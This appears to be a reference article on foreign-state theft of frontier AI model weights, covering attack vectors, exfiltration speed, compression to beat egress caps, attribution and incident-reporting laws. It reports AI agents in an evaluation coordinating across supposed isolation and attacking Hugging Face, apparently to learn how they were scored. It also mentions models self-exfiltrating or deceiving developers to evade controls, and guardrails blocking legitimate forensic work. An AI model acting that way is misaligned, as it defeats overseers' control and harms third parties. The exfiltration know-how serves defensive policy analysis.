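# Theft of Frontier AI Model Weights by a Foreign State as a Security Shock

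## Model weights, their theft and what would make it a security shock

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns in training. They are stored in files that can be copied like any others. Anyone with a copy, the matching software and enough chips can run the model without help from the company that built it. A company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars to produce the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at a given time. Foreign intelligence services therefore have a reason to want them. Officials in the United States, where most of the leading laboratories are based, worry most about China.

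Governments sometimes respond to a disaster or a spy scandal by creating agencies, powers or budgets within months, after similar proposals had failed for years. A security shock is an event whose discovery has that effect. Nobody can say from experience whether a foreign state's theft of a frontier model's weights would be one, so the evidence is indirect and comes from technical studies, reporting rules, court records, old spy scandals, polls and war games. Most of it is American and concerns China, though some cases come from Britain, Taiwan and South Korea.

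### What a copied file is good for

To run a language model, software cuts a prompt into tokens (fragments of words, about four for every three words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and multiplies those lists by the weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every possible next token. It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The order of these operations is the model's architecture. The weights contain everything the model learned, and the training data is not used at this stage.

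A thief who has the weights needs two more things to run the model, according to RAND (2024), the American policy research organisation. One is computing power for inference, the technical name for running a finished model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The other is the model's architecture, which is much less information than the weights. An engineer can memorise it, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights. By comparison, training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's first author, said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that a thief avoids spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more if talent and infrastructure are included. These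 figures are old, and Nevo was already describing the costs as rising rapidly.

The file containing a model's weights is small for something so valuable. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Whether a theft is a security shock depends just as much on what the thief still lacks. One page of text costs half a cent to generate, but serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies at once on military or scientific work, takes many chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. An intelligence service could run a stolen model for its own analysts on a modest cluster, but it could not match the owner's volume. The thief also lacks the training data and most of the working knowledge that produced the weights. With the file alone, the thief can fine-tune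 the model (train it a little further for a special purpose), but building its successor would be much harder.

The thief also lacks the later versions. Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours. If that is the lead, a single theft would move a Chinese laboratory forward by about half a year, and the stolen model would lose value each time the victim released a better one. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to five American AI companies in September 2026 that a theft by China could wipe out the country's lead at a click (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters). He might be right on the day of the theft, but the gap would then open again unless the thief stole the next model too or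 had the chips and people to carry on alone. A stolen model that is good at AI research would also help its new owner build the next one, though it is hard to say from outside the laboratories how much.

### Stolen weights, stolen ideas, distillation and open release

News reports use "stealing American AI" for several different things, and most of them would make poor candidates for a shock.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how behind a model, as distinct from its weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study that follows up its earlier one on weights, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that stolen weights give a thief immediate capability, while a stolen insight gives an advantage that carries over to every model the thief trains afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of tuning a model on people's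 judgements of its answers. A rival that had obtained this method before publication would not have gained a model, but could have made every later model of its own more usable. They cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, or roughly a threefold gain a year. However, a thief needs computing power, data and engineers to act on an insight, and a poorly equipped one may have to sell it on.

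Stealing weights overlaps a little with stealing the ideas behind them, since weights also reveal some of the innovations that went into them. The more important difference here is that stealing weights leaves more traces, because it involves moving terabytes out of a company, which defenders can notice. An insight can leak through an overheard phone call or, as participants in RAND's workshop attested, casual talk at a party. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described staff warnings, some from before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, that outsiders including foreign governments could get sensitive technical information with relative ease. If a government had done so, the theft might never be discovered.

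Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a powerful "teacher" model. The copier never touches the weights, and may be a paying customer who breaks the terms of service. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, and that it is not illegal in itself. American agencies accused Chinese firms of distillation on an industrial scale in 2026, so it gets most of the headlines.

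In the last case, developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, as many do, including most Chinese developers. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers like such models because they can run them on their own machines and change the settings. They also report that Alibaba, a Chinese company long known for open releases, is holding back the weights of its latest flagship. RAND leaves published models out of its study because there is nothing left to steal. Open release also makes the damage from a theft harder to establish. If a free model of similar strength appears a few months after a theft, an official who wants to state the loss has to explain what the thief gained in the meantime.

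### Theft, discovery, disclosure

A theft of model weights can involve three events: the theft itself, when the weights are copied; discovery, when the victim, or a government that warns the victim, learns of the theft; and disclosure, when the public learns of it. Months or years may separate these events, and discovery and disclosure may never happen. A government can act on discovery alone, by quietly changing its rules or sending investigators, but the theft can alarm the public only after disclosure.

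An espionage case at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 did not involve weights, as far as anyone has said, but it shows on a small scale how spying is discovered and then disclosed. Prosecutors allege that an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, hid an encrypted audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Security staff found it on 30 September, two days after he allegedly planted it, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and the Justice Department announced the arrest on 13 October. Disclosure therefore took thirteen days from discovery, even though the victim had found physical evidence and gone to the police. The staff could not read what the recorder had stored, so a victim can know that a spy was at work without knowing what was taken. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had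 wrongly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office*.

As of November 2026, no laboratory or government has publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole the weights of a leading AI model. Alper wrote around the start of October that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights were known. RAND found one irreversible leak of a model that ranked among the most capable of its time, Meta's language model in March 2023, and arguably a second, a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both files ended up on the open internet, and nobody has publicly tied either leak to a state. Claims that go further rest on opinion. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, said on a podcast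 that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside them. The article gives no evidence for that figure, and the presence of spies would not show that weights had been stolen.

The lack of recorded thefts is reassuring only to the extent that a victim would notice a theft and disclose it. In his letters to the companies, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the committee that deals with China, asked for data on every known attempt to get at their weights, so he evidently did not assume he already knew of them all.

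### Three conditions

Clear attribution, a measurable loss and public alarm seem most likely to distinguish the hacks that become security shocks from those that do not. Disclosure alone is not enough, since many disclosed hacks leave the news within a few days.

Attribution here means establishing that a foreign state was behind the theft, and it can be held to three standards of proof. Technical attribution uses traces of the intrusion, such as the tools, the servers and the operators' habits, and it usually identifies a group of hackers. The link from that group to a government is weaker, because states hire contractors and intruders can borrow each other's tools. Intelligence attribution adds intercepted messages and human sources. It can identify the person who gave the order, but its conclusions are judgements of probability, and agencies can seldom publish the evidence behind them.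 A criminal conviction requires public proof beyond reasonable doubt, and what prosecutors have to prove depends on the charge. Economic espionage in US law (18 U.S.C. 1831) means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that it will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. Ordinary trade-secret theft (18 U.S.C. 1832) requires no link to a state, so a conviction for it can leave open whom the thief was working for.

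NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies but describes the conduct only as "likely with Chinese government awareness". Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standard for written intelligence analysis, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, and being aware of something is much less than ordering it. The OpenAI case does even less to implicate a state. A court filing describes regular contact between Alfozan and a Saudi royal who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, according to NDTV, but the charge is unlawful interception of conversations, and it names no state as the culprit.

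Measurable loss is damage that someone can state as a quantity, in money, months of lead or lives. The loss from stolen weights is hard to measure because the victim still has them. The cost of training measures what the thief saved, which may have little to do with what the owner lost. Months of lead are closer to what worries governments, but the estimate depends on which tests are used to compare the two countries' models. Deaths would be a clear measure, but they could only come later, from a use of the model that investigators traced to the stolen copy. Any figure may also come long after the theft is reported, when people are paying less attention.

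Public alarm means wide and lasting concern, visible in polls, press coverage and pressure on elected officials. A day of bad headlines isn't enough, because almost any story about Chinese spies and AI will get that.

| Condition | Clear | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A government names the responsible state without hedging and publishes evidence, or a court convicts someone of economic espionage for that state | Officials say "likely", or a court convicts a person or company without reaching a state | No named culprit, or only speculation in the press |
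| Measurable loss | A government or an independent body publishes a figure in money, months or lives, and shows how it got there | Only the victim's own figure, or a stand-in such as the training cost | Only words such as "grave" |
| Public alarm | Concern stays high in polls for months, the story holds the front pages for weeks, and voters press their representatives | One or two of these signs, or a spike that soon fades | Coverage stays in the trade press |

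The cut-offs are judgement calls, and someone else might reasonably put the border between clear and partial elsewhere.

The outcome needs a yardstick too. The following scale is this reference's own coding and comes from no published source:

- 0: no change
- 1: new rules
- 2: new powers, or a new office inside an existing agency
- 3: a new agency, or a transfer of responsibility from one agency to another

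The scale is crude. It ranks changes by their form, regardless of whether they worked, so a new agency that does nothing scores above a strict and well-enforced rule. It also leaves out spending, though doubling a counter-intelligence budget may matter more than opening a new office. Its advantage is that two people scoring the same case should usually arrive at the same number.

### Why shocks change some institutions and not others

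Political scientists have studied the step from event to reform for decades, and their work suggests that the three conditions are incomplete.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely independent streams in government. The first is the problems officials notice, the second is the proposals specialists have developed over years, and the third is politics, meaning elections, the national mood and who holds office. Reform becomes possible when the three meet. A crisis can open a "policy window", but the window closes soon, and someone whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur must have a proposal ready. Attribution, loss and alarm all belong to the problem and the mood, so Kingdon's account adds two conditions, a ready proposal and a sponsor. For weights, both exist in outline. RAND's five security levels, a scale of protection, could form the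 basis of a rule, Coxon has called for mandatory background checks, and Khanna is at least positioning himself as a sponsor. None of this amounts to a drafted bill for a new agency.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and called the ones that move an issue up the agenda "focusing events". A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests greater harm to come, and concentrates that harm on a place or community. The public and policymakers also learn of it at almost the same time. A theft of weights fits the first parts of this definition fairly well and the last one badly. The public hears about an oil spill when the oil reaches the beach, but a company's lawyers and the FBI may know about a stolen file for weeks before anyone else, which gives them time to decide how to describe the theft and whether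 to describe it at all. Birkland also found that events have more effect where organised groups are ready to use them. Oil spills had environmental campaigners to do this, while hurricanes had few comparable advocates and led to less argument over policy.

Loch Johnson, who worked for the Senate's investigation of the intelligence agencies in the 1970s, proposed a "shock theory" of how Congress oversees them. On his account, legislators usually patrol half-heartedly until a scandal or failure that stays on the front pages sounds an alarm. They then become firefighters for a while, holding inquiries and passing some laws, before going back to patrolling. The theory makes the condition of public alarm more precise, since sustained coverage is what moves members of Congress, and it implies that the effect is temporary. But it is about holding spy agencies to account, and a theft of weights would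 primarily be a private company's failure, so Congress might direct its inquiries and laws at the company.

Amy Zegart's work gives the least reason to expect quick reform. Her *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies* presents evidence that policymakers understood the terrorist threat before the 2001 attacks and knew the intelligence agencies had to change, but could not carry out the reforms that several commissions had urgently recommended. She attributes this failure to the nature of bureaucracies, the self-interest of presidents, legislators and officials, and the division of power in the federal government. The book-length version, *Spying Blind*, draws on more than 300 reform recommendations and interviews with more than 70 senior officials, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Amy Zegart Guest-Blogging This Week*. The book traces 23 missed chances to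 disrupt the plot to organisational weaknesses that nobody had fixed.

Zegart's account has critics. *Erik Dahl reviews Amy Zegart, Spying Blind* praises the book but notes that not all experts accept organisations and bureaucracies as the main explanation for the September 11 attacks. *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (Zegart, Rovner and Long, 2006) debates her thesis in the journal *International Security*. Her main evidence comes from the decade before a disaster, so it is most directly relevant to the present, when officials and staff have been warning about weights for years without a theft to point to. The evidence for the period after a disaster is thinner. According to the Hoover Institution's *American Spies Are Fighting the Last War, Again*, American spies became adept at countering al-Qaeda after 2001 but struggled once they also faced China, Russia and cyberattacks, because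 agencies are built to last and stay suited to the enemy they already know. If that is right, a shock can produce real change that suits the event that has just happened.

So all three conditions could hold and still not be enough. Even if a government named China without hedging, published an estimate of six lost months, and the polls stayed high into the following year, the FBI, the NSA and the Commerce Department could each claim the job of guarding the laboratories. Their committees in Congress could take their sides, and the companies could argue that vetting every engineer would delay them by more months than the thief gained. The president might also respond by speeding up AI development and leaving the security institutions much as they were. After the arrest at OpenAI, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, promised to protect American intellectual property, but the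 lesson he drew was that "winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative". A theft of weights would strengthen that argument.

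## Technical studies of how a state could steal weights and what defenders would see

A government cannot identify the thief or assess the loss until someone notices the theft, and the signs a victim would see depend on how the thief got in. Most work on that question builds on RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff from frontier AI companies, and looked for public evidence of each method they suggested.

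### RAND's attackers and security levels

The RAND study lists 38 "attack vectors", or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Several are problems that security teams handle every day, such as unpatched software and stolen passwords. Others go through suppliers, the building or the staff, for example by bribing or extorting employees or getting a spy hired. The list even includes an armed break-in. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods, though RAND's examples mostly involve targets other than AI developers, such as government agencies, nuclear plants and software companies.

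RAND also ranks attackers in five classes by their money, skill and staff, and defines a security level to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who that means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual hackers for hire, capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
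| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State groups that can mount such operations more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that a leading state cares about most |

For each method and each class of attacker, the experts scored the likelihood that a single operation would succeed from 1 to 5. They gave eight of the 38 methods a 1 for the three weaker classes and higher scores for states, so a company with thorough defences against criminals may have done nothing about those eight. The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic security, so their scores are not the odds of stealing from OpenAI or Google.

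The experts largely agreed about weak attackers and disagreed about strong ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, including states, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND settled on a demanding benchmark of two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" without new technology and probably help from the national security community. Nearly everyone now uses the framework because it gave laboratories and officials a common vocabulary, but its numbers on theft by a state are a rough average of widely differing opinions.

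### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, which a small office might have, takes about 22 hours, or about 44 hours at two bytes per weight. The links out of a large data centre are far faster. At 100 gigabits per second, copying the one-terabyte file takes 80 seconds, so it could finish before anyone reads an alert.

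The size of the weight file protects it only if the defender restricts outgoing traffic, which security engineers call egress limiting. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The limit must still let customers' answers through, but text is small. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user generates ten pages a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes. A cap that allowed for a million such users would let out 30 gigabytes a day, and a thief who took over the entire allowance would still need 33 days to remove a terabyte. Images, voice and video would require a much higher cap, which would make theft faster. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests keeping the most capable models behind the tightest limits,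 where they would only answer short questions from a weaker model that writes the full text for the customer.

Slowing the thief down also gives the defender more chances to notice. In the model that Brown and colleagues use, defenders have the same chance p of spotting the intruder each day, so the intruder's chance of finishing unseen after T days is (1 − p)^T. If p is 1 per cent, a theft that takes 180 days succeeds about one time in six, while one that takes five days succeeds about 95 times in 100. Their experiments suggest that compressing the weights could cut a covert transfer from months to days. They tested this in full only on models of 1.5 and 7 billion weights, far smaller than a frontier model. If the result holds for frontier models, a cap on outgoing data based on the uncompressed file size is too loose by a factor of 16 or more.

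RAND's experts argued heatedly over these limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to the business. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) names Anthropic as a company that uses them. The limits don't stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive, and they don't cover a second copy on a less protected system. Defending against both means keeping few copies, letting few people near them and logging every access. If a thief stays within normal traffic, those logs may be the only trace of the theft.

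### Plans for security against states

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn RAND's top security level into specifications. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 whose working groups include security engineers from frontier laboratories. The standard is meant to defend against an operation of about 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. That budget would be too large if the thief only wanted to avoid the cost of a training run, which was a few hundred million dollars in 2024. But the draft is mainly intended for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, whose weights would be worth more.

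The design keeps the weights in "enclaves" with no connection to outside networks, each inside a single building. Hardware limits how much data can leave, so the limit holds even if every alarm fails. Anything larger has to travel on encrypted physical media, which may rule out training one model across several sites. Only people with the highest clearance may enter unescorted, and never fewer than two at a time. The design depends on the weights being much larger than whatever the laboratory needs to send out. If that stopped being true, other controls would be necessary, according to the paper.

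The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to, which suggests that none has reached it yet. The task force also doubts that a private company can vet its staff well enough to counter a state, and asks whether this will need classified contracts or new legal authority. The draft is probably the closest thing available to a ready-made proposal for a government responding to a theft, and it would point legislators towards new vetting powers fairly quickly.

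RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes an SL5 facility that operators could build today with proven technology, using strict separation between systems and "data diodes", which let data through in only one direction. This only partly departs from the 2024 verdict, because the facility only runs finished models, with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects, which excludes the chatbots that millions of people use.

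That is consistent with Nevo's essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from about a year earlier. He wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation, and that full-scale secure facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. A laboratory can have a secure building now if it gives up most convenience, but it would still have to protect the model during training, when researchers work on it every day. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still calls securing weights against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security.

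These defenses do little to protect the ideas behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same method to algorithmic insights and found 44 attack vectors. Participants rated attacks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

### What the laboratories say about their own protection

AI laboratories describe their security measures but say little about how secure they are. OpenAI told reporters that it invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states, and that its main code repository does not contain model weights (The Indian Express, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*). *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a Financial Times investigation that found OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices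 with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the National Security Agency sits on its board. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter. Anthropic says it vets staff strictly and monitors for insider risk. In the filing for its stock-market listing in November, it wrote that people "seeking employment under false identities" had already targeted it, and that state-backed actors might put pressure on employees after they join.

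An older version of Anthropic's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gives the clearest statement of which attackers a laboratory expects to keep out. Its ASL-3 standard covered criminal groups, corporate spies, the company's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It did not cover states that specifically targeted Anthropic, and the company wrote that it expected to need a higher standard for them. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. On Nevo's reading in 2025, its competitors had promised less. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures for a comparable danger. These commitments may have changed too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed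 to withstand cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitment.

Recent break-ins suggest that AI companies are far from SL5. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to get into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there into some internal systems, including the main code store. In late October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive model details. The Indian Express's account of the two incidents mentions no weights. Still, if three people with a commercial AI model can get that far, a state with a thousand specialists could presumably get further. OpenAI had begun to respond in August, when a senior executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure.

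### From an intrusion to a named state

Suppose a laboratory does find that someone has copied its weights. Working out who did it involves several judgements, each resting on the one before:

1. Investigators reconstruct the intrusion from logs, leftover files and the servers the intruder used. For weights, they would want to know which account read the files and how much data left.
2. They compare the tools and habits with earlier intrusions. If enough of them match, they assign the case to a known group, which usually has a codename.
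3. They try to connect the group to an organisation, using clues such as its working hours, its other victims and its operators' mistakes.
4. They judge whether a government ordered the operation, tolerated it or only benefited from it.
5. Officials decide whether to say any of this in public.

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2015) describes attribution as reducing uncertainty on the tactical, operational and strategic levels. It argues that "attribution is what states make of it", meaning that the answer depends on skill, time and political stakes as well as forensic evidence. That is mildly encouraging here, because a government would put far more effort into investigating the theft of a frontier model than an ordinary hack. Florian Egloff's work on public attribution separates finding out who carried out an attack from telling the public what it means. A government can identify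 the attacker and still decide not to tell the public, for example to protect a source or a trade negotiation.

The delays vary a lot. The FBI blamed North Korea for the hack of Sony Pictures 25 days after the company discovered it in November 2014. When attackers broke into Microsoft's Exchange mail servers in 2021, Microsoft named a Chinese state-sponsored group on the day it disclosed the attack, but the American government and its allies took another four and a half months to accuse China's Ministry of State Security. The White House took about seven months to publicly blame North Korea for the WannaCry ransomware of 2017. All three attacks were easy to notice or became public early. Someone copying weights would try to go unnoticed, and RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay hidden for years. By the time the victim discovers the theft, it may have deleted the logs that step 1 needs.

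Analysts also rate their confidence, usually as low, moderate or high, based on how good their evidence is. In October 2026 the security company TrendAI examined an intrusion by a suspected Chinese group and identified the group, with low confidence, as one it calls Earth Lamia, Infosecurity Magazine reports. That is a weak answer at step 2, and identifying the ministry would take two more steps.

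Even physical evidence can leave a state's role unproven. In the case of the recorder at OpenAI, National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that prosecutors have surveillance footage of Abdulrahman Alfozan near the conference room, a second, similar device from his bag, and searches about concealing recording equipment. They also allege that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which his wife and son left the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The complaint does not establish that the Saudi government was involved, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

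Investigators could also start from the stolen copy. Brown and colleagues tested hidden marks in the weights that let an owner show that a model found elsewhere is theirs, and judged them efficient and reasonably robust. The marks would help if a Chinese company launched a product that closely resembled the owner's model, but not if an intelligence service ran the model only for its own analysts, because the owner would have no copy to check.

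### The Hugging Face breach

In an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's openly available AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking abilities, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test would score them.

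An investigator who saw only Hugging Face's side of this would have had reason to suspect a state, because hundreds of coordinated workers with good technical skills and no interest in money look a lot like an intelligence service. The source was identified within days because the agents' owner had complete records and came forward. It might have taken much longer if the owner had been less careful or had feared lawsuits.

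When Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyze the attack with advanced closed models, the models' guardrails wrongly flagged the work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so the investigators switched to open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A laboratory whose weights were stolen could run its own model without the guardrails, but a smaller victim could not.

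When weights are stolen, the laboratory's own AI models are also possible suspects, and RAND's five classes of attacker do not cover them well. Thiergart and colleagues count models that might copy themselves out of a laboratory as a separate kind of insider threat, though their first draft has no measures aimed specifically at it. A government that accused Beijing in the first week might have to withdraw the accusation a week later. A state that had stolen the weights could also suggest that the laboratory's own AI agents had done it, and after July many people would find that plausible.

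### Who is known to have tried

States target AI developers. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google reported in September 2026 that Chinese groups had gone after proprietary AI research and models, and that their targets included organisations that only use AI, in government, the military, healthcare and the media. The security company Proofpoint has followed a China-aligned group it calls TA419, which has been trying since at least April 2025 to steal the passwords of AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms. These specialists know a lot about what the US government may do next, but they don't have model weights. In 2023 an outsider took details of GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal Slack channels, but The Indian Express does not link the incident to any state.

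These cases show interest, and RAND's scores show what capable attackers could probably do, but neither shows how often states steal weights. Estimating that would require knowing how many operations states have aimed at weights and what share of those the victims detected, and nobody outside the intelligence services knows the first number. RAND's national security interviewees said that the public never learns of the vast majority of the major state operations they knew about, so RAND warns against counting only detected attacks.

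The lack of reported thefts so far could mean that no state has tried hard, perhaps because states can learn enough from published models and hired engineers. It could equally mean that a state succeeded in 2025 and is still inside the network.

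## Reporting rules and past disclosures: would the public learn of a theft?

A laboratory that discovers a theft of its weights can call the FBI, warn its customers or keep quiet, and the law limits that choice less than one might expect. The most important rules for the leading American companies are state laws in California, New York and Illinois, a European code of practice, and the disclosure rule for companies listed on American stock exchanges.

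| Rule | Does it cover theft of weights? | Who hears, and how fast | Does the public hear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Only if it leads to death or injury | State emergency office, 15 days | No, only an anonymised yearly report from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Only if it leads to death or injury | Office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | No, only an anonymised yearly report from 2028 |
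| Illinois, SB 315 (core duties from 2028) | Apparently only if it leads to death or injury | State emergency agency and Attorney General, 72 hours | Apparently only an anonymised yearly report from 2029 |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Yes, with no injury needed | EU AI Office, five days | No duty to publish |
| US stock-market rule (listed companies) | Yes, if investors would consider it important | Public filing, four business days after the company decides that it is | Yes, unless the US Attorney General allows a delay |

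### The injury condition in three state laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". Theft of model weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the text in *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation. An intelligence service that copied the weights and ran them for its own analysts would injure nobody, or nobody whom an investigator could easily connect to the theft, so the law would not require the company to report it.

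The rest of the definition doesn't help much. One part covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can mean more than $1 billion in property damage, and a laboratory might well value its stolen model above that. But the damage has to come from something the model does, such as a cyberattack without human supervision, so the loss of the file doesn't count. Companies must also warn the authorities within 24 hours of an imminent danger to life, but only if the event already qualifies as a critical safety incident. A laboratory would, however, have to report a model that deceived its developers to get around their controls if this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if nobody was harmed. A company could therefore have to report a model that escaped by deceiving its developers, but not a foreign state's theft of the same model.

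The July 2025 draft of California's reporting rule covered thefts that could lead to safety risks, but an amendment of 5 September added the condition of injury or death, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. A legislative analysis from the following week, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the narrowing to incidents that "actually result in harm" among the changes meant to address opponents' concerns. The newspaper asked who had made the individual edits, and staff of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said they could not answer.

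Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which works on threats to human survival, told the paper that stolen weights should be "a huge, huge red flag", since the theft makes the later injuries possible. That seems right insofar as the law is meant to give warning. A company could reasonably object that the clause also covers unauthorised access, so without some condition it might have to report every suspicious login to a server that holds weights. But legislators could have met that objection by limiting the duty to confirmed copying.

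New York's bill looked stricter at first. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required companies to report a theft of weights if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The State Senate's press release, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, used a dangerous model "stolen by a malicious actor" as an example of what companies would have to disclose. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) replaces the old definition with California's and copies its wording on the theft of weights exactly. New York kept a much shorter reporting deadline than California, but it will rarely apply to thefts of weights.

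Illinois seems to have followed California and New York. An earlier version of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same injury condition, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the enacted law's core requirements as substantially the same as those in the other two states. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, which must cover the protection of weights, and the company must publish a redacted copy of their report within 30 days. An auditor might discover a theft, although the company could probably redact that finding on security grounds.

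Even a theft that did injure someone might never become public through these laws. California and New York exempt the reports from public-records requests, as does the earlier Illinois text. California's emergency office may pass a report to legislators, the governor or the federal government, but CalMatters (2025) notes that their copy may be redacted. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027 and must leave out anything that would compromise national security or a company's cybersecurity. In California, a company that failed to file a required report would risk a fine of at most $1 million.

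### The European code and the stock-market rule

The European Union has the clearest rules on reporting stolen weights. Companies that sign its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", within five days of learning or reasonably suspecting that their model was involved. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

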